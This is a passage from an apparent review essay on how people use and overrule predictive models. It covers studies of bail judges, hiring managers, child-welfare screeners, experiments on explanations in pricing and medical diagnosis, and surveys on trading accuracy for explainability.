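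Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. An estimated 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have done so if everyone had been released, which implies a rate of only about 9 per cent among those detained. The judges may therefore have detained people who were safer, on average, than those they released. The 9 per cent figure is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the estimate for all defendants would change it by about six points.

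| Outcome | Judges compared with | Share of judges who did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Any misconduct | The score they saw | 90% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | The score they saw | 91% |
| Any misconduct | A black-box model using the same inputs | 95% |
| Any misconduct | Choosing at random whom to release | 69% |

The result for random choice is the least certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and they report again in the abstract that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the score.

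On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Compared with the points score, the black-box model would have lowered it by only 0.4 percentage points. In this court, overruling the interpretable model reduced accuracy much more than choosing it over the black-box model did.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the score, so discretion can help. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group and found that both weighed the score's inputs in almost the same way but used other information differently. The weaker judges were more willing to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They also gave too little weight to the officers' warnings, which helped to predict misconduct.

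Irrelevant events also influenced the weaker judges. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the other defendants over their next four shifts, while the stronger judges' release rate hardly changed. One defendant's crime is almost no evidence about the risk of releasing an unrelated defendant.

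In a survey, the stronger judges said they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges said they put more weight on race and other demographic factors. Years of experience did not predict which judges did well. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but the study included only 62 judges, so this may not hold elsewhere.

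### Whether the judges had other aims

The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so omitted payoffs are less of a problem than in most settings. But judges may care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, or pursue aims the law does not allow. Angelova and colleagues tested several such explanations.

The researchers repeated the comparison using only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and got similar results. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the score did. The fairer judges tended to be more accurate, so they do not appear to have given up accuracy for fairness. The researchers also divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the score, so leniency towards the young, for example, could not explain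 the overall result.

None of these groups would show that a defendant was a single father whose children needed him at home. So some judges may have accepted more misconduct for humane reasons the study could not detect. Such reasons would have to be common to explain why so many judges did worse than the score. They also could not justify an override that released one single father instead of another who was less likely to miss court.

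Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes research by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that allows for more of these possibilities. Using 758,027 decisions from New York City, Rambachan tested whether judges' preferences, or information missing from the data, could explain their choices. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This does not conflict with the 90 per cent in the other city, because a judge can do worse than a score on misconduct and still make choices that a plausible aim could explain. Rambachan stressed that whether an algorithm would do better depends on the goals of the justice system.

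Judges may also want to avoid blame. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how Kentucky judges making bail decisions began to receive recommendations as well as predictions of risk. The predictions stayed the same, but the economist Alex Albright found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows official advice has less to fear if the defendant commits a crime.

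Elections may have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges who faced a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The model leaves out whether a judge keeps the job, and few people would want its designers to add that. An override is therefore not justified just because it served some other aim.

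### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms constantly struggled to keep staff, and the typical worker left after 99 days. They introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25 per cent longer.

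Managers could still hire whomever they preferred. They saw the colour but not the formula behind it, which belonged to the company that supplied the test. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant ahead of a higher-rated one, and divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose a manager has three green applicants and two yellow ones, and hires one of each. The yellow applicant was hired ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. The most possible was six, if the manager had hired both yellows, so the exception rate is a third. The average rate in the study was 22 per cent.

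Hoffman and colleagues studied 445 managers, comparing those at the same location who faced similar applicants. Managers whose exception rate (how often they overruled the test) was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time on average. This is a correlation between managers, so it does not show what share of individual exceptions were mistakes, or how many managers had good judgement.

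The firms' records didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because every green applicant had turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this was less likely, and found the same pattern.

They also faced a version of the selective-labels problem, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Some applicants whom managers passed over got a job at the same firm a few months later, which provided a partial answer. Greens who had to wait stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them and 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though the difference from the yellows could be due to chance. If the managers had spotted qualities that the test missed, the people they hired as exceptions should have stayed longer than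 the people they passed over.

A manager might reasonably prefer a fast worker who quits sooner to a slow one who stays, so length of stay could be a misleading measure. The researchers checked output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. This makes it unlikely that managers were giving up length of stay for productivity, but output per hour would not show whether they had picked people who were kinder to callers.

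People in these jobs worked alone on a single task. The managers who hired them did not usually supervise them afterwards, and so had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more when the work is complex.

Evidence about doctors is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from guidelines. But they also cite research showing that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Although guidelines are not predictive models, doctors who depart from them must also judge which details of a case justify an exception.

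### Child-welfare screeners who saw the wrong score

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county began to show them a score from 1 to 20, which combined the predicted chance that the authorities would later remove the child from home with the predicted chance that someone would report the family again. If the risk of removal scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

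The county later discovered that a fault had given some families the wrong score, partly because the system had read some of their past records as zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether workers could tell when the model was wrong, an experiment nobody could ethically have run on purpose. They studied 11,802 calls from before and after the score's introduction, and compared the score each worker saw with the one the model should have produced.

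The workers noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. When the correct score would have required an investigation, they were about equally likely to order one no matter how low the displayed score was.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of the calls that the system marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overruling the system. At lower scores, workers showed little sign of noticing overestimates.

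The results of the investigations suggest that the workers were right to investigate families whose scores were too low. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15 per cent of the others. Selective labels limit this evidence, because nobody visited the families the workers had decided not to investigate. An offer of services is also another official's judgement, possibly based on the same records, and does not show that a child became safer.

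Because of the fault, the model lacked inputs that the workers still had. They heard the call and could open the family's records, where the correct information was still available. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to read the records before the score existed, and that new recruits who had always had a score might do worse. The study therefore shows that people can make up for a model's missing inputs when they have another way to find them, but not that these workers could have improved on a model that was working properly. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not calculate how often the workers' overrides helped.

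The score was also never meant to settle whether to investigate. A worker might trust its estimate of risk and still decide against an investigation because another one had just ended. Counting disagreements with the score would classify that decision as an override, even though the worker did not dispute the prediction. Similarly, doctors objected to a neural network's diabetes advice because of the cost.

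### Seeing the model and seeing the case

The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study could see exactly what their model used, and 90 per cent of them did worse than the model. The child-welfare workers saw only a number, with no explanation, and still caught many of their model's errors. Only the workers' model was broken, so this difference does not show that seeing inside a model makes people worse at overruling it. None of these studies compared people who could read a model with similar people who could not, which would take a controlled experiment.

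The contrast suggests that people need good information about the case as well as about the model. Most of the judges made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, and hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to discover a decisive fact that the model lacked. The child-welfare workers had the caller's account and years of records.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation of the score could have helped or harmed the workers. If the screen had listed the inputs, someone might have noticed a zero beside a family with a long history and reported the fault much sooner. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, which had allowed them to correct the score.

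## Controlled experiments: whether seeing inside a model improves decisions

Researchers can test whether an explanation would help or mislead people like the child-welfare workers. They give everyone the same cases and predictions, and change only how much of the model people can see.

### Pricing apartments with the formula on the screen

For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people on an online job platform. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. The model used either all eight facts or only two, and people saw either its formula or just its prediction. The two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same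 prediction, to the nearest $100,000, for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

The shorter formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it gives $1,015,000.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. Those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the short formula guessed the model's predictions best, and those who saw the long one did worst. The short formula therefore gave people the kind of understanding that Buijsman says most explanations fail to provide.

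This understanding did not improve people's estimates. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-fact black box. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model alone made better estimates than people using a model. Those people still did better than people without one.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large mistake. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The short formula priced it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see a formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not.

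The other apartment was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the short formula predicted $1,190,000. People without a model priced it most accurately, and people who saw a formula made larger errors than people with a black box. The evidence from this apartment is weaker, because the formula and black-box groups did not clearly differ in how far they moved from the model's prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave similar results.

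One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. People who knew the formula could work out its inflated price and still had that figure in front of them when they gave their own estimate. People with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they had written down a lower figure. Another possible reason is that the numbers in the formula overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment.

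In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they knew there was a model. Those who then saw the model's formula corrected its mistakes about as well as those who didn't. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, didn't ask them to guess the model's prediction, so that guess could not act as an anchor. People who saw the formula still corrected fewer of the model's mistakes, but the difference largely disappeared when a message warned them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This result fits overload better than anchoring as an explanation, although a message that tells people where to look would probably help no matter what had distracted them.

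The researchers had used the formula to design the apartments that the model would misprice, because they could see how much it would add for an extra bathroom. Reading the rule helped people searching for faults, as it did in the pneumonia project, but not people paid a few dollars to price one apartment after another. The participants were not estate agents, and professionals with more time might do better. The experiments also covered only one linear model and one kind of mistake.

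### People who know something the model does not

Someone who has information that a model lacks should be able to improve on its predictions. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people waste much of this advantage by averaging:

final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's estimate

The mistake is to use the same weight w whether or not one knows anything useful. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 tubs of ice cream on each of two Saturdays. The manager, who tends to guess high, would predict 120 for the first. On the second there is a street festival, which the algorithm doesn't know about and which usually adds 60 sales, so the manager would predict 180. Always averaging their predictions gives 110 and 140. It would be better to accept the algorithm's 100 for the first Saturday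 and add 60 for the festival on the second, making 160. Averaging changes the algorithm's prediction too much on the ordinary day and too little on the festival day.

Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. People tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, which raised their prediction errors by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people which inputs the algorithm used, and errors fell by 25 per cent. In a third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of information the algorithm lacked, which cut errors by 34 per cent.

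This is the best evidence that people make better predictions when they can see what a model leaves out. It also supports publishing a list of a model's inputs, since the list helped even when the algorithm was a black box. The benefit may be smaller in medicine. A doctor's private information is often an impression, for example that a patient seems frailer than the records show, and it is hard to know how much to adjust a prediction for it.

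In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) told people which facts a model lacked. They asked 664 Americans to predict the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a prediction from a model that used only five. The model lacked the number of full bathrooms, a rating of the materials and finish, and the type of heating. Its accuracy was 69.8 per cent, compared with 80.6 per cent for a model with all eight facts.

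| What people learned about the missing facts | How much closer than the model they came to the true price, on average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $17,466 |
| A notice at the start | $15,560 |
| A notice at the start and a reminder beside every house | $20,226 |

All three groups beat the model, but neither group that received a notice was significantly more accurate than the group that received none. Among people who had spent less time browsing homes for sale, the single notice made predictions slightly worse. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the notice may have reduced trust in the model without helping people adjust for its gaps. One participant ignored the model's predictions because the model was missing information. The repeated reminders avoided this problem and led more experienced people to combine the model's prediction with the missing facts.

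The design of the task may explain why the notices did so little. People practised on twelve houses and saw the true price after each one. With only eight facts to look at, even the group without a notice learned to adjust for bathrooms and finish. Holstein and colleagues expect, but have not tested, that reminders could help more in child-welfare work, where workers have hundreds of facts to consider and may never learn whether a decision was right.

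A notice about missing inputs can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. In the full set of house records, heating predicted price well by itself, but adding it to the model would have raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the model's other inputs already contained most of the same information. Someone who adjusted the prediction heavily for heating would therefore have overcorrected. Participants didn't make this mistake, perhaps because ten of the twelve practice houses had the same type of heating.

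Radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and also ignored the overlap between the two, according to research by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). Suppose the odds that a patient has pneumonia are 1 to 4, and a shadow on an X-ray multiplies those odds by four, making the probability 50 per cent. A model's prediction based on the same shadow also gives 50 per cent. The doctor should stay at 50 per cent, because the prediction adds no new information. A doctor who treats it as separate evidence will multiply the odds by four again and reach 80 per cent.

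Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) develop a mathematical theory of this problem in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, in which the value of advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. A list of inputs would show the doctor that the model had used the same X-ray, but not how much of the evidence they shared.

### Explanations that arrive after the prediction

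Many experiments with doctors test post-hoc explanations of a black box, so they provide little evidence about models that people can read. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied whether such explanations protect hospital clinicians from a biased model. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. The clinicians worked in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and was asked to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

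*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that a standard model's predictions, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the decline.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This was a clue to the bias, but highlighting shows only which part of the image influenced the model. A clinician would still have to realise that thin bones are a sign of age and that the model was using age as evidence of disease. A written explanation that said this would have been easier to act on and might have had a different effect.

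Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, also did little to improve surgeons' accuracy in one experiment. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes the experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review judged only eight studies, about one in six of those it assessed, to have a low risk of bias.

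Tests that leave out the difficult cases can produce more favourable results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but the researchers showed people only correct advice. When the advice is always right, anything that persuades people to follow it will improve their accuracy.

Xu, Hu and colleagues measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Its help raised average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent.

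| What people saw with the AI's prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (percentage points) | Change when it was wrong (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Only how confident the AI was | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| An explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, because people were following the advice more closely rather than judging it better. Written explanations still produced the highest average accuracy, since the AI was usually right. Compared with showing only the prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that was right more than about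 58 per cent of the time. A developer who chose explanations by average accuracy alone could therefore pick the kind that does the most harm when the AI is wrong.

Most of the average gain in accuracy came from harmless moles, where the AI's help raised accuracy by about 11 points. Because half the photographs showed melanomas, the average implies a gain of only about 1 point on those. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary check would value this help far less than the average suggests.

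The language model wrote its explanations to fit the first model's prediction, so they did not describe how that model had worked. When the first model mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, for example, the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Doctors do look for asymmetry, so this sounded convincing. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The language model was GPT-4V, and newer models may write explanations that are more accurate, more persuasive or both.

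Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary-care doctors the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph from a wide range of skin conditions. Without help, the doctors' first choice was right in 11.5 per cent of cases, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They improved most when they saw only the AI's prediction. Xu and colleagues report that the doctors resisted the AI's errors, but doctors who start with an accuracy of 11.5 per cent have few correct answers that bad advice could change. The study therefore doesn't show that doctors would be equally resistant on a task they normally do well.

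In both groups, people who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis did worse when that suggestion was wrong. This agrees with the third apartment experiment, in which people who had already given their own estimates caught the model's mistakes equally well with or without the formula. Asking people for their own judgement first may protect them from bad advice more than an explanation does.

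### When a better model makes people less careful

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to check an AI's advice as the AI improves, so a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a weak system is right about 75 of 100 job applicants. A recruiter who checks its advice corrects 12 of the 25 mistakes and wrongly overrules two correct recommendations, leaving 85 correct decisions. A stronger system is right about 82 applicants, but the recruiter accepts all its advice, so only 82 decisions are correct.

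Dell'Acqua tested this idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and judge the applicants' mathematical ability. The data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare the recruiters' choices with real scores (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). The Harvard D3 Institute reports that recruiters who had the lower-quality AI were less likely to choose its recommended candidate automatically. Collins quotes the writer Ethan Mollick's summary that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with the low-quality AI or none.

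The experiment varied the AI's accuracy, not how much of its workings recruiters could see. A readable formula might cause the same carelessness if it made people more confident in a model, but the evidence that it does is weak. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the short formula were slightly more confident in the model than people with the eight-fact black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The second experiment did not clearly show the same difference. Recruiters hired for a study also don't have to work with the people they choose, so they may be less careful than they would be in their own firms.

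Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found the opposite problem in a fact-checking experiment. People did not respond enough to an AI's confident predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information rather than because they underrated the AI. Explaining the AI to them would not correct that overconfidence.

Agarwal and Moehring conclude that the AI should decide the cases it is confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people, who should still see its prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing beyond what automating the confident cases achieved alone. This division of labour suits fact-checking, where the predicted outcome covers most of what people want. It would suit the choice of a diabetes drug less well, because a model can be confident about HbA1c while ignoring the patient's weight.

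### An experiment on what a model leaves out

No professionals in these experiments were told explicitly what a model omitted. Holstein and colleagues did tell their participants, but those participants were members of the public, and only about a quarter of them had spent a lot of time looking at homes online. The experiments also scored people on a single target, such as a price or a diagnosis, so they can't show whether people who see a model's objective make better choices on the outcomes the objective leaves out.

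A better test could use patients whose results on several treatments are already known, such as those in the TriMaster trial. Researchers could ask doctors to choose a drug for each patient, using a model that predicts only HbA1c. They could divide the doctors at random into groups that see:

- the predictions alone;
- the predictions, the target and a list of inputs;
- the same information and a sentence naming the missing outcomes;
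- the predictions and a formula that doctors can read.

The researchers would need to report each outcome separately and count how often doctors chose the drug the patient eventually preferred. A combined score would bring back the problem of who sets the weights.

The cases should include some in which an omission matters and some in which it does not, because a notice that only made doctors suspicious would lead them to overrule the model in both. A further group could receive misleading information, to check that doctors respond to a notice's content and not just its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a control of this kind, in which researchers shuffled the contributions of different inputs to an insulin dose and showed the faulty explanations to clinicians without warning them.

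Testing whether doctors can spot hidden treatment effects would require a separate experiment. Researchers could give some doctors the graphs of an additive model that contains a false protective effect, and give others only its predictions. The asthma example is now too well known, so they would have to add a less familiar false effect to the model.

The experiment would also have to be large. If doctors' scores typically varied by 15 percentage points around the average, two groups of about 140 doctors each would be needed for the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a recent radiology experiment, had between 23 and 30 physicians in each of its four groups. Finally, the test should run for months, because doctors may stop reading a notice that appears beside every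 prediction.

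## Surveys, citizens' juries and law: what people ask of a model

The experiments measured whether explanations improve decisions. People may also want an explanation even if it doesn't change the decision, and some philosophers think they are entitled to one. In surveys, most people value explanations they can have without any sacrifice, but how much accuracy they would give up for one depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

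### When an explanation costs accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about various uses of AI and rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was that each system be explainable even if it performed accurately. "Explainable" meant that someone could explain a decision in non-technical terms, which is less demanding than requiring a readable rule. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Whether the system decided or only advised made no clear difference. Representative samples in both countries gave average ratings of about 3.7.

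People rated explanations as more important when a decision had high stakes or involved a scarce resource. In an experiment that varied both, ratings were 0.85 points higher when a vaccine protected against a deadly flu rather than a mild one, and 0.49 points higher when there was very little vaccine rather than plenty. The system's accuracy mattered much less. People rated explanations only slightly less important for a system that was 90 per cent accurate than for one that was 60 per cent accurate.

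Nussberger and colleagues then asked participants to move a slider between a system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants favoured accuracy, and they favoured it more when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions in which they had rated explanations as most important. These answers are consistent, because participants did not have to give up accuracy when they rated the importance of explanations. Someone hoping for the last dose of a vaccine has more reason to want an explanation and also more reason to fear a mistake.

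The preference for accuracy was weak. In both slider studies, the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people leaned the other way. In the larger study, of 1,344 people, stakes and scarcity had tiny effects. The slider is also a poor guide to real choices, because a system that is never accurate is useless however well someone explains it. With tabular data, people usually face an accuracy gap of a few percentage points.

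### Two citizens' juries

Survey respondents answer in seconds. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries that spent five days on the question. Each had 18 members of the public, one jury in Manchester and one in Coventry, who heard expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios and voted on which of three systems to use:

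- System A was less accurate than human experts, but people could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B was as accurate as experts, and people could know which facts mattered but not how.
- System C was more accurate than experts and gave no explanation.

| Scenario | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
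| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Assessing offenders in the criminal justice system | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical scenarios, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. Some pointed out that stroke patients seldom ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis. In the other two scenarios, jurors wanted explanations so that a rejected applicant could do better next time, an offender could change, and people could find and correct bias.

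Some jurors also doubted that accuracy meant much outside medicine. They did not think there was necessarily one best person for a job, and one juror considered accuracy less important in criminal justice because the data were so subjective. These jurors were questioning the target against which accuracy is measured, and fewer jurors voted for the black box in the areas where they raised these doubts.

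That pattern is suggestive, but the scenarios differed in other ways. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on recruitment and justice were people who might use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff. The juries also disagreed about recruitment, with Manchester's votes split equally among the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors choosing B.

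Doubts about the data did not always change votes. Jurors noticed that hospitals have few records of how very ill patients do after a kidney transplant, because patients must be fairly well to receive one. The same selective-labels problem complicates studies of bail, and the jurors noticed it without reading any model's rule. Even so, 33 of the 36 chose the black-box model for kidney transplants.

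### Why Danish respondents seemed to disagree

A Danish survey from the same year, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), appears to contradict the juries. It used a conjoint design, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary options that differ in several features at once, and researchers work out how much each feature influenced the choices. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the survey for Singapore. The table shows the four features of most interest for policy; the type of decision and the severity of the illness account for the rest of the weight.

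| Feature of the medical AI system | Weight in Denmark (1,027 people) | Weight in Singapore (596 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the doctor or the system is responsible | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| How well someone can explain its decisions | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Whether anyone has tested it for discrimination | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| How well it performs | 6.6% | about 9% |

Performance received such a low weight partly because of the options offered. In a conjoint survey, a feature's weight depends on how much its best and worst versions differ. If every flat on a list costs between £300,000 and £302,000, buyers will seem not to care about price. In both surveys, every system performed at least as well as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have raised the weight of performance. They also described performance in words, such as "somewhat better", so respondents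 didn't know how many correct diagnoses they would be giving up for an explanation.

The Danes and the jurors therefore answered different questions. Only the jurors had to accept a system worse than human experts to get a full explanation. The best level of explanation in the Danish survey only required decisions to be as explainable as a physician's, so a black box would qualify if someone could explain its decisions that well.

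### Newer surveys of patients and job seekers

The largest recent survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), collected answers from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of those who answered the relevant question, 70.2 per cent preferred an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and a comprehensible decision path to one with "a higher accuracy" and no comprehensible path. The share ranged from 63 per cent in Asia to 81 per cent in South America. The wording made the explainable system sound accurate enough and didn't specify how much more accurate the other one was. The survey also only included patients who agreed to fill in the form. Both this survey and the one in Singapore took place in 2023, so opinions may have changed since.

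Explainability had more weight than accuracy among dermatology patients (26.6 per cent against 20.6 per cent), according to a study by Haggenmüller and colleagues that *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes. The University of Michigan's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports that accuracy outweighed every other feature in an American survey of 3,000 adults, conducted in December 2024. But *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes those features as concerning data quality, performance, governance and oversight by clinicians, so the result is weak evidence about whether people prefer accuracy to explanation. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review from August 2026, found that effectiveness is generally a key influence on choices, particularly in clinical settings, but that preferences vary with context.

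The clearest figures come from a survey on hiring. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of systems that might screen their own applications. Unlike the Danish survey, this one gave error rates as numbers.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
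|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Offering an explanation affected respondents' choices a little less than half as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. Respondents did not value explanations more when errors were more common, which counts against the idea that people want explanations only to catch mistakes. However, the survey described every safeguard as free and did not test whether any of them worked.

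### What clinicians say

Clinicians show a similar split between wanting explanations and accepting lower accuracy to get them. Van der Veer and colleagues mention an earlier survey of 170 physicians in which 88 per cent preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them to give up accuracy for it. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists assessing the spread of lung cancer were more willing to adopt AI with explanations than black-box AI.

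Clinicians give explanations lower priority when they have to rank what they want from a model. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* (2026) surveyed about 2,700 physicians in China, who ranked five qualities of a system that prescribes drugs. Convenience and proven efficacy had average ranks of 1.9 and 2.0, compared with 3.5 for explainability. Nearly half thought that proving efficacy required data from patients like their own.

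*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025) reports interviews with clinicians about software that reads heart traces. Most did not need to know how an algorithm reached its answer as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. Several compared the algorithm to their own instinct, which they could not fully explain either. Some said emergencies left no time to study reasons. The 14 critical-care experts in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) valued explanations particularly in complex or unfamiliar cases, where a doctor has less experience to check the advice against.

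*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (2026), an experiment with written cases, found that physicians who received more information about an AI tool viewed its use no differently from those who received less.

People still want explanations, and many still rank accuracy higher when a less accurate system would be clearly worse. But the public does not always put accuracy first. The patients in 43 countries chose the explainable system even though it was less accurate by an unstated amount.

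### Asking about a model with a disputed goal

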